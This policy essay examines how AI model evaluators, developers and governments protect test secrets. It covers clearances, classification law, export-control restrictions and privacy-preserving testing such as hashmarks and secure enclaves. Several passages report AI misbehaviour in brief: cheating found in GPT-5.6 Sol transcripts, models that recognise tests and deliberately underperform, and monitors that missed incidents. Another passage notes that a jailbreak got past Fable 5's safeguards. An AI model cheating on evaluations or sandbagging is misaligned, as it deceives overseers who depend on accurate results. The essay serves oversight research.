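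Ordinary contractors face milder restrictions under the rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which are meant to stop a company from using inside information to win work, writing requirements that favour its own bid, or judging its own products. A contractor that sees other companies' trade secrets while advising the government must sign an agreement with each of them to protect the information and use it only for that job. It may also have to give up bidding for related work. The government began rewriting its purchasing rules in 2025, but these principles are decades old.

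This bargain suits evaluators better than clearance alone. Developers left Scale AI when Meta bought nearly half of it, and a rule against ownership by a competitor would have addressed their concern. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, so they would probably give up little by promising never to build or sell a competing model. Apollo already refuses investment from the companies it tests. Irregular's investors might be more reluctant to rule out a profitable line of business.

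The sponsor relationship suits evaluators less well. METR takes no money from AI companies so that it can criticise them, but a centre that depends on one agency would find it hard to criticise that agency. Developers might also share less if the evaluator had to disclose its affairs fully to a government that regulates them, buys their models, or both. A ban on competing binds the organisation but not a researcher who leaves to join a rival developer.

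Evaluators and developers could adopt the bargain without a government sponsor. An evaluator could write a ban on competing into its charter and sign matching agreements with every client. But in the government's version, an official can withhold a contract from a company that breaks the rules. Without a sponsor, developers would have to enforce the rules themselves, and they have few other evaluators to turn to.

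### Should evaluators have clearances?

The best reason to clear some evaluators is that certain tests need classified knowledge. If the best information about a weapon is secret, a tester without clearance can't fully judge whether a model's answer is correct, or more dangerous than what is already public. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about foreign hackers. METR learned that it was a target in May only because somebody tipped it off.

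Losing foreign experts would be serious in a field with so few experts. In the imaginary nonprofit, a quarter of the staff could not work on classified projects, whatever their skills. An evaluator that wanted more classified work would also have a reason to prefer Americans when hiring, even for unclassified projects.

Publication could suffer even more. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report, METR could still tell readers about the removal and how much the missing material mattered. An evaluator with a classified result might not be able to disclose even that much. It could challenge the classification, but the agency has 60 days to answer before the evaluator can ask DCSA for help, and an appeal to an independent panel can't begin until 120 days have passed. By then the public might have been using the model for months. If the result leaked to a newspaper, the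 evaluator would still have to treat it as classified.

A clearance also gives the government a way to punish an evaluator. Contractors normally have strong legal protection. Over the past year, the office that hears their cases reviewed 1,024 draft statements of the reasons for denying or revoking a clearance, and rejected 90 of them as factually or legally inaccurate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because of its ties to Chris Krebs, who as a government official had publicly rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An evaluator that got most of its income from classified contracts might tone down a report that could embarrass an administration, for fear of the same treatment.

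These burdens are much smaller if only a few people have clearances. A separate cleared team could handle the tests that need classified knowledge, while the rest of the evaluator kept publishing and hiring from anywhere, under private rules about conflicts of interest. But the uncleared staff would still hold most of the developers' secrets, so most of the money for better security should go to the systems those staff use.

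## How far are governments already involved?

A government can affect an evaluator's work even if the evaluator has no security clearance. The US and British governments run their own tests on AI models and also pay to use the models. In June 2026, the US government decided who could use two of them.

### Governments as evaluators

CAISI, the US government evaluator, was renamed and given a narrower job in June 2025. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors and foreign influence in models from rival countries. He also asked it to make voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 let CAISI test their major new models before and after release.

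CAISI's mandate in 2025 was to lead unclassified tests. Classified testing has involved other agencies, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, and the NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts communications. SiliconANGLE mentioned reports in April 2026 that the NSA and CAISI already had access to Claude Mythos Preview while the Treasury was still seeking it.

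Britain's AISI is part of a government department, so its testers are civil servants. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. In its job advertisements, AISI has required a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record, and strongly preferred candidates who could pass the government's counter-terrorist check. Some posts require more vetting. AISI can also hire foreigners, whereas a US contractor would have to keep them away from almost all classified work.

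These checks are lighter than a US Top Secret investigation, but AISI's staff face a penalty that private evaluators' staff don't. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant who makes a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations can go to prison for up to two years. A METR employee who leaked a similar transcript would more likely face dismissal, a lawsuit or a charge of stealing trade secrets. Neither vetting nor the Act does much to prevent honest mistakes, such as the loosely worded instructions that may have contributed to AISI's testing incident in July.

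The public can request AISI's records under freedom of information law. But the law has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence, which together could cover most records of a pre-release test.

AISI argues that state evaluators can use national-security information in their tests, such as what a government knows about particular attackers. It also wrote, before February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for a test to certify a model as safe. The US government has since started using a test score to help decide which models to treat as dangerous.

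### Governments as customers

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer that large can ask for things that a regulator could demand only with a law behind it. In early 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The NSA, which is part of the department, reportedly had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by April, even though another part of the department was trying to exclude the company.

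Governments also buy evaluations, and the UK government is one of Irregular's clients.

### The June order and the ban on two Claude models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

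PPC Land described this as the 30 days before public release. But *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by another law firm, Taft, says the 30 days come before release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The government may therefore see a model before any other outsider and then help choose who sees it next.

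Developers get some promises in return. Pillsbury, also a law firm, lists protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Developers want the same protections from private evaluators, and METR has at least published how it tries to provide them.

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licensing system. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Trump could not have created one without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. But courts can do little if a company gives in to an informal request.

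Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power to restrict two Anthropic models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, while trusted organisations had private access to Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards. On June 12 the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using either model, because a jailbreak had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

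The legal basis was export control, which Congress designed mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology out of the wrong countries. Export control worked quickly here because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, and the government then has to look for other chokepoints.

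Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. This timing is slightly off, because the framework wasn't finished until August. In June the government could use only the order, its export powers and requests to companies. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after one such request.

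### A framework nobody can read

The White House said on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework. The government then released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

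In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The public text of the order doesn't go that far, but a company that saw Anthropic lose two models for 19 days has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

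The NSA may also be doing more than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't name the models or the sources, so outsiders can't check how many there were besides Anthropic's two.

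### Where do private evaluators fit?

It isn't clear whether private evaluators have any role in the framework. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the order allows the government to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which may or may not include METR. If evaluators count as trusted partners, the government can influence which of them see a covered model early. If they don't, a developer might have to finish with the government before it knows how much time is left for anyone else.

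*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House wants the industry to police itself, but that some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies told Curi that the field has always been small, which is true but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

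Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord on September 29 that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Booz Allen, the contractor that once employed both Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its large staff with security clearances would give it an advantage over METR if the government wanted auditors who could read the classified benchmark.

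METR has already adjusted its rules to account for government restrictions. The four-level scheme it published in August puts models "with government restrictions on access" in the third category, alongside private models and models with their safeguards off. A model's sensitivity can therefore change without any change to the model itself. Fable 5 was public for three days, restricted for nearly three weeks and then public again. If METR had been testing it, transcripts that any researcher could open on June 11 should have gone behind an information barrier on June 12.

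A government decision about who may use a model now affects who can read a transcript inside METR, a private nonprofit. METR hasn't named the restricted models it had in mind or described any limits on staff by nationality, and the category doesn't mean that METR holds classified information.

### When does a private result become a state secret?

Most private test results escape classification because the government doesn't own or control them and nobody produced them for it. That is one of four conditions in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. There are three others:

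- An official with the right authority must make the decision.
- The information must concern one of a list of subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction, scientific matters relating to national security, and the weaknesses of important systems.
- The official must be able to describe the damage that its release could reasonably cause.

Under the rules for defence contractors, information a company produces on its own can become classified only if it contains classified information the company already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Giving CAISI a copy doesn't obviously make the company's own copy classified.

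A score on the NSA's benchmark is different, because the government wrote the questions and ran the test. The score and the list of attacks the model managed could both be classified from the start. A developer without cleared staff might learn that its model is "covered" but not be allowed to know why.

Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts only if the facts together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and that connection meets the four conditions. For example, four developers might each report to CAISI that their model can carry out a different stage of an attack on a power company: finding a way in, moving through the network, taking over the control equipment, or hiding the traces. Each report might be unclassified, but officials could classify a table that combined them, because it would show that someone with access to all four models could attempt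 the whole attack.

METR could draw up the same table from its own confidential work with four developers. Unless the government had commissioned that work or acquired rights in it, officials would have no basis for classifying METR's version. The government could therefore keep its table in a safe while METR's was stored on an ordinary company computer, protected only by contracts.

#### Nuclear weapons

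Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons can be secret no matter who produced it. Data about their design, manufacture or use is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tested this power in 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can use the Act to silence someone who worked out a secret independently.

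A language model could do what Morland did, but much faster. If its answer came close to a real weapon design, the transcript might be Restricted Data, and an uncleared evaluator would have no reliable way to tell, even by asking the model whether the answer was right.

The NNSA's tests of Claude avoid this problem. In 2024 its specialists began questioning Claude in a Top Secret environment to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They could recognise a correct answer, and Claude's answers would stay off unclassified systems. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as homework about reactors. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier. In preliminary tests announced in August 2025,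 the classifier sorted about 96% of these conversations correctly.

The public therefore knows how well the filter did on artificial conversations, but not how much someone who got past it could learn from Claude. The second result is about a private company's product, and it is probably classified because government staff produced it using classified knowledge. This secrecy is easy to defend, because people in a weapons programme who learned that Claude had got a particular part of a bomb right would know which of Claude's answers to trust.

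#### Foreign staff

Export law limits who can receive information without making it secret. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export to that person's country. The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees, and they don't cover published information. They probably don't cover most test scores either, because nobody can learn how to build or run anything from a score. They are more likely to cover details of how a developer trained a model, or code for a hacking tool.

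The June ban went further than these ordinary rules. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, it applied to everyone who wasn't a US citizen, including permanent residents, and it covered using the models as well as receiving technology. If Anthropic had been able to keep its American users, evaluators would have had to take any foreign staff off tests of Fable 5 at once. Irregular, which had most of its staff in Israel in 2025, would have been in a worse position.

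| Form of secrecy | What brings a test result under it | Can it cover results a private firm produced by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | The government owns or controls the result, or someone produced it for the government | Generally not |
| Atomic Energy Act | The result contains nuclear weapons data | Yes on paper, but no appeals court has ruled on it |
| Export controls | Someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner | Yes, though Americans can still share it with one another |
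| Agreement with the government | The company consents | Yes, whatever it consents to |

### The cryptography findings

The last row of the table probably explains the most important recent case. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, perhaps because dates would help outsiders work out which model was responsible and how long it took.

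The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Neither they nor the government has said that the findings are classified. The findings would be hard to classify because they are private results, and the companies may simply have agreed to keep quiet.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed this when Faisal wrote. VandeHei also reports the request and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei adds that Google had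 told the government about similar but lesser progress, and that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. So people already knew that Claude could do original work in cryptography. The December statement added that AI had found weaknesses in something the internet relies on.

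Knowing that AI can find such a weakness is useful to an attacker, even without the method. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign laboratory could spend $50 million looking for one and would value finding it at $1 billion. The laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that today's AI can find one, and that if so, its own team would have a 50% chance of finding it. The search then has an expected value of $25 million, half its cost. Once two companies announce that they have succeeded, the 5% rises to nearly 100%, and the expected value rises to about $500 million.

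Saying what is unaffected also narrows the search for what is vulnerable. The companies said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and Faisal notes that RSA-2048, a widely used standard, had not been broken. METR warns its staff about this kind of disclosure by exclusion. But the companies could hardly have said nothing, because they and the NSA wanted everyone to move to the newer standards quickly and had to give a reason.

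Investors reacted without knowing any details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. VandeHei says the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anyone who knew about it then could have made a great deal of money, though nobody has been publicly accused of doing so. METR had staff inside Anthropic from August to October, and neither organisation has said whether those staff learned of the findings.

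Secrecy of this kind has worked before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a national encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics published the method around 1990, and IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The 2026 findings are unlikely to stay secret for 16 years, since two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other and a third was making progress. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

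### What evaluators stand to gain and lose

An evaluator that works with a government can get regular warnings about hackers and help with tests that need classified knowledge, as in the NNSA's work on Claude. Governments can also investigate thefts and prosecute thieves, which no evaluator can do.

The most obvious risk is that a government will press a developer to soften or delay a result. A developer that needs government contracts, or fears another directive like the one in June, may agree. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access would then have to decide whether to object. It might not know that a government was involved, since the developer could redact the passage and cite confidentiality.

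Selective secrecy is hard to notice. According to Caputo and colleagues, the White House promoted the companies' reassuring statement on cryptography on social media while keeping its own testing framework private. Officials may not classify information to hide embarrassment or restrain competition, and people who hold classified information can challenge its classification. Those rules don't apply when a company informally agrees to stay silent. Nobody has to record a reason, and the information never automatically becomes public. In some ways, formal classification would be better for the public.

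Foreign governments also have reason to worry about losing access. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, PPC Land reports. Less than two weeks later, the US government barred foreigners from using the newer Mythos model. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, so the ban didn't end cooperation with close allies. But it showed foreign governments that rely on American models, or on American evaluators' reports about them, that their access can end suddenly.

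Evaluators that work across borders may have to choose between governments. Suppose Irregular found that an unreleased American model could disable a type of equipment used in British power stations. Its British client would want to know immediately, but Irregular's contract with the developer would probably forbid disclosure, and a US directive might make it illegal to tell the British. Irregular could ask the US government to warn the British government, but could not make sure that it did.

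## Can a model be tested without either side seeing the other's secrets?

Confidentiality rules, clearances and secrecy laws protect information after one organisation has given it to another, but it may be safer to hand over less. Researchers have tried several ways of testing a model without showing the developer the questions or letting the evaluator see inside the model. In August 2026 Google announced what it called the world's first "double-blind" test of a proprietary, advanced model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the test in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

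### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, which arises when the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide and the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

Developers want to hide a model's weights, its design and how they trained it, all of which could help an evaluator test it better. Evaluators want to hide their questions, answers and scoring methods. A developer doesn't usually need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator sends to the model, but that reveals the test.

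Both sides also want a result they can trust. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and changed the emission controls during them. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

Test questions can also leak by accident, if a developer logs them and later trains on the logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

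Hiding the test from the developer can also make it less effective. After an early METR test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from better access and information.

### Promises not to keep logs

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator uses the developer's API and the developer promises not to record the questions. AISI has called for such guarantees. Some developers already offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could check that the developer was keeping its promise. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private"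 set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the API.

The promise also has a safety drawback. Without its own logs, Anthropic could not have searched for the incidents at Irregular and would have had to rely on Irregular, which had not noticed them.

### Hashmarks: publishing the questions but not the answers

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites store passwords this way, so that they can check a password without keeping a readable copy. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applies the idea to dangerous-capability tests:

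1. Several experts write questions and answers in their field. They hash each answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who never sees the answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor throws out any question that too few experts answered, or for which their hashes differ.
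4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and their hashes.

Anyone can then grade a model with a simple comparison:

```
published = slow_hash(correct answer, question)
attempt   = slow_hash(model's answer, question)
the model is right if attempt = published
```

Hashing the question with the answer gives the same answer a different hash for every question, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes and use it on the whole test. The attacker can still guess, so the hash function is deliberately slow to make guessing expensive. This table shows how long one processor would need to try every possible answer to a single question, and what the computing would cost.

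| Possible answers | At one second per guess | At one minute per guess | Cost at one second per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | Less than a cent |
| 1 million | About 12 days | About 1.9 years | About $14 |
| 1 trillion | About 32,000 years | About 1.9 million years | About $14 million |

On average, the attacker would find the answer halfway through. The costs are based on five cents an hour per processor core, roughly the rate Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) paid for a rented machine in *Attestable Audits*.

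An attacker who rented 1,000 processors could cut the twelve days to 17 minutes for the same $14. A state could afford even the trillion guesses. Bricman suggests settings that take about a minute per guess, which would multiply all the costs by 60. These settings would also slow honest users, who would need about 17 hours on one processor core to grade 1,000 answers.

An attacker can have a language model list the most likely answers and try those first, instead of trying every possibility. If the right answer is among the top 100, the attacker will find it in under two minutes at one second per guess. Bricman replies that such a model already had part of the answer. That is true, but the hashmark would still show an amateur which guess was right.

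Publishing only the number of correct answers wouldn't solve this. Bricman points out that an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total moved. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, an attacker could work out the whole answer key in at most 201 attempts, one to get a starting score and no more than two for each question.

The questions themselves can be dangerous. Someone who reads a question about what could replace a restricted ingredient learns that a substitute exists, just as attackers learned from the December cryptography statement that there was something to find. Bricman accepts that questions may draw attention to a subject, and that visibly hiding the answers may make people more determined to find them. One remedy is to mix in many harmless questions as decoys. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing every important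 one.

Hashmarks also can't stop a developer from misreporting its score, since the developer does the grading. And they work only for questions with one short, exact answer, because a single different character changes the whole hash. They could test whether a model knows the name of a chemical, but not whether it can spend ten hours breaking into a network.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can run the model and the test together without letting either side see the other's secrets. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer, and even the company that owns the computer is not meant to be able to read its contents.

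The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so anyone who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

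Even with encryption, the program inside the enclave might send the data to somebody, so each side uses attestation to check which software is running. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. Each side compares these with the hashes of the software it expects. Ideally, all of that software is open and anyone who builds it gets an identical copy, so an outsider can confirm which program a hash stands for. Each side also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, which proves that the report is new.

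Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides request an attestation report and check it.
3. The developer sends its model and the code to run it through an encrypted connection. The evaluator sends its questions and scoring code in the same way. They may first exchange fake versions so that each can write code that works with the other's.
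4. Each side reviews and approves the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients.
6. The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears with it.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the code itself may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can't see how the developer has combined these operations, but it knows none of them can copy its questions elsewhere.

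Enclaves reduce the need for trust, but both sides still have to believe that the chip's manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and won't conspire with the cloud company. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that people can choose whose attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of these enclaves could then expose the model and the questions.

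### What have the pilots shown?

Much of this work uses PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In 2024 OpenMined ran a small pilot with AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it. Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built their prototype in 2025. In 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried a more intrusive kind of test on a much larger model, using an enclave service from the company Tinfoil. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported the results for Tinfoil in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

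| Project | Model | Test | Hardware | Reported overhead of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public biology dataset | NVIDIA H100 | Under 5% |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors | About double the cost |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Reading the model's internal activity | Eight NVIDIA H200s | 33–38% |
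| Google, OpenMined and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private harmful-content prompts | One NVIDIA H100 | Under 5% |

Both "under 5%" figures are general ones for this type of chip, not measurements from the pilots.

In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 71 seconds was computing time. People took up the rest, even though they were all on the same call and nothing truly secret was involved. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Such delays are a serious problem for evaluators who get a new model for only a few days.

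Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because its enclave couldn't work with graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or word-fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but its detailed figures show that this ratio is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

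They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model running on a graphics chip. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an underestimate like this would make the model look safer than it is.

The prototype's most useful feature is the record that the enclave signs after the test and publishes in a public log. The record ties together the hashes of the model, the test and the result. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave can prove that it is running the model that earned that score, so a developer can't have one version tested and quietly sell another. The record doesn't prove that the score reflects the model's full ability, because a model that recognised the test could still underperform deliberately.

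Pour Demain's test shows that enclaves can also support white-box access. The auditor could record and steer the model's internal activity, while other controls restricted what left the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33–38% for this kind of access, with 33.4% for GLM-5.1, the model used in the test. Ordinary use of a model in an enclave has an overhead of about 5–7%. Most of the difference comes from the many extra instructions that the inspection tool makes the main processor send to the graphics chips, which the enclave has to encrypt. GLM-5.1 is openly available, so the test didn't put anyone's secret model at risk.

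Google's pilot involved real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

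That protection depended partly on Google. The test ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The engineers also couldn't rewrite all of Google's code using open components, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything that handled its prompts. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an enclave can keep test questions out of a developer's ordinary logs and training data, but weaker evidence that it could stop a developer determined to see them.

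Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model from 2025 that fitted on one chip. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves couldn't span several graphics chips, but NVIDIA now supports enclaves that span up to eight, and Pour Demain used eight. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many machines. According to the write-up of the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could reveal details of a model's design.

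Developers and governments are interested in taking this further. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with Irregular, describes designs for protecting both a customer's data and the model. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

Mathematical tools might one day replace some of the trust in hardware. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a paper about OpenMined's software, lists several, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without showing what went into it. A developer could use one to prove its score on a benchmark. But Schnabl and colleagues say proofs for AI models are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves, and Bucknall and colleagues found that the existing proposals let the developer see the whole test.

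### Escrow, site visits and remote access

A trusted third party, or escrow body, could do the same job as an enclave with much less new technology. The developer would give it the model and the evaluator would give it the test. It would then run the test, report the result and delete everything. Bucknall and colleagues think this could work but would be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control. The escrow body would also need to be neutral.

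An escrow body would also need excellent security. Evaluators rarely hold model weights today, but the escrow body would hold them, along with several evaluators' answer keys, at least while each test was running. That would make it a more attractive target than any evaluator. It could avoid moving the weights by sending an inspector to run the test in the developer's data centre, but then the developer's staff would control the building and the machines.

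Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic. The weights stay with the developer, and the evaluators can look closely at the model and ask its makers questions. But the developer owns the computers, so it could record the test. The evaluators also learn a lot about the company, and they keep that knowledge when they leave.

Remote white-box access gives an evaluator some of the same tools over an API. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that looking inside a model can uncover risks that its answers don't show. As with a site visit, the developer can see everything the evaluator does. The evaluator also receives data that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, which was the reason for the exit controls in Pour Demain's enclave.

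A government can instead bring the model to its own secure site, so that the questions stay with the government. The US did this when nuclear specialists questioned Claude in a Top Secret environment. Few private evaluators could persuade a developer to agree to such an arrangement.

### What still leaks, and who reads the transcripts?

No method hides everything. Anyone who receives even a single score learns how capable an unreleased model is. Whoever rents the enclave knows when the test took place, how long it ran and how much hardware it needed. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive.

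| Method | What still leaks | Does it suit long agent tests? |
|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging promise | The questions, if the developer breaks its promise; the transcripts go to the evaluator | Yes |
| Hashmark | The questions, to everyone; any answer that someone can guess | No |
| Enclave that releases only a score | The score, the timing and the amount of hardware | Poorly, because nobody can read what happened |
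| Enclave that releases the responses | The same, plus whatever the responses reveal to the evaluator | Partly, if the agents need no outside connections |
| Escrow body | Everything, to the escrow body's staff; the result, to both sides | Yes, if its staff can read the transcripts |
| Developer's premises | The test, to the developer; what visitors see and hear, to the evaluator | Yes |
| Remote white-box access | The test, to the developer; clues about the model's design, to the evaluator | Yes |

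The strictest version of the enclave works best for tests a computer can mark. With GPT-5.6 Sol, such an enclave would have released only a single time-horizon figure, with no sign of the cheating that METR found in the transcripts. AISI has built a tool called Transect to help its staff follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript, which suggests that automatic scores aren't enough for its tests either.

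A second AI model inside the enclave could read the transcripts and report only its conclusions. But an AI search missed one of the Irregular incidents, and Anthropic's new reasoning monitors would have missed another, so a human would need to check at least some of the transcripts.

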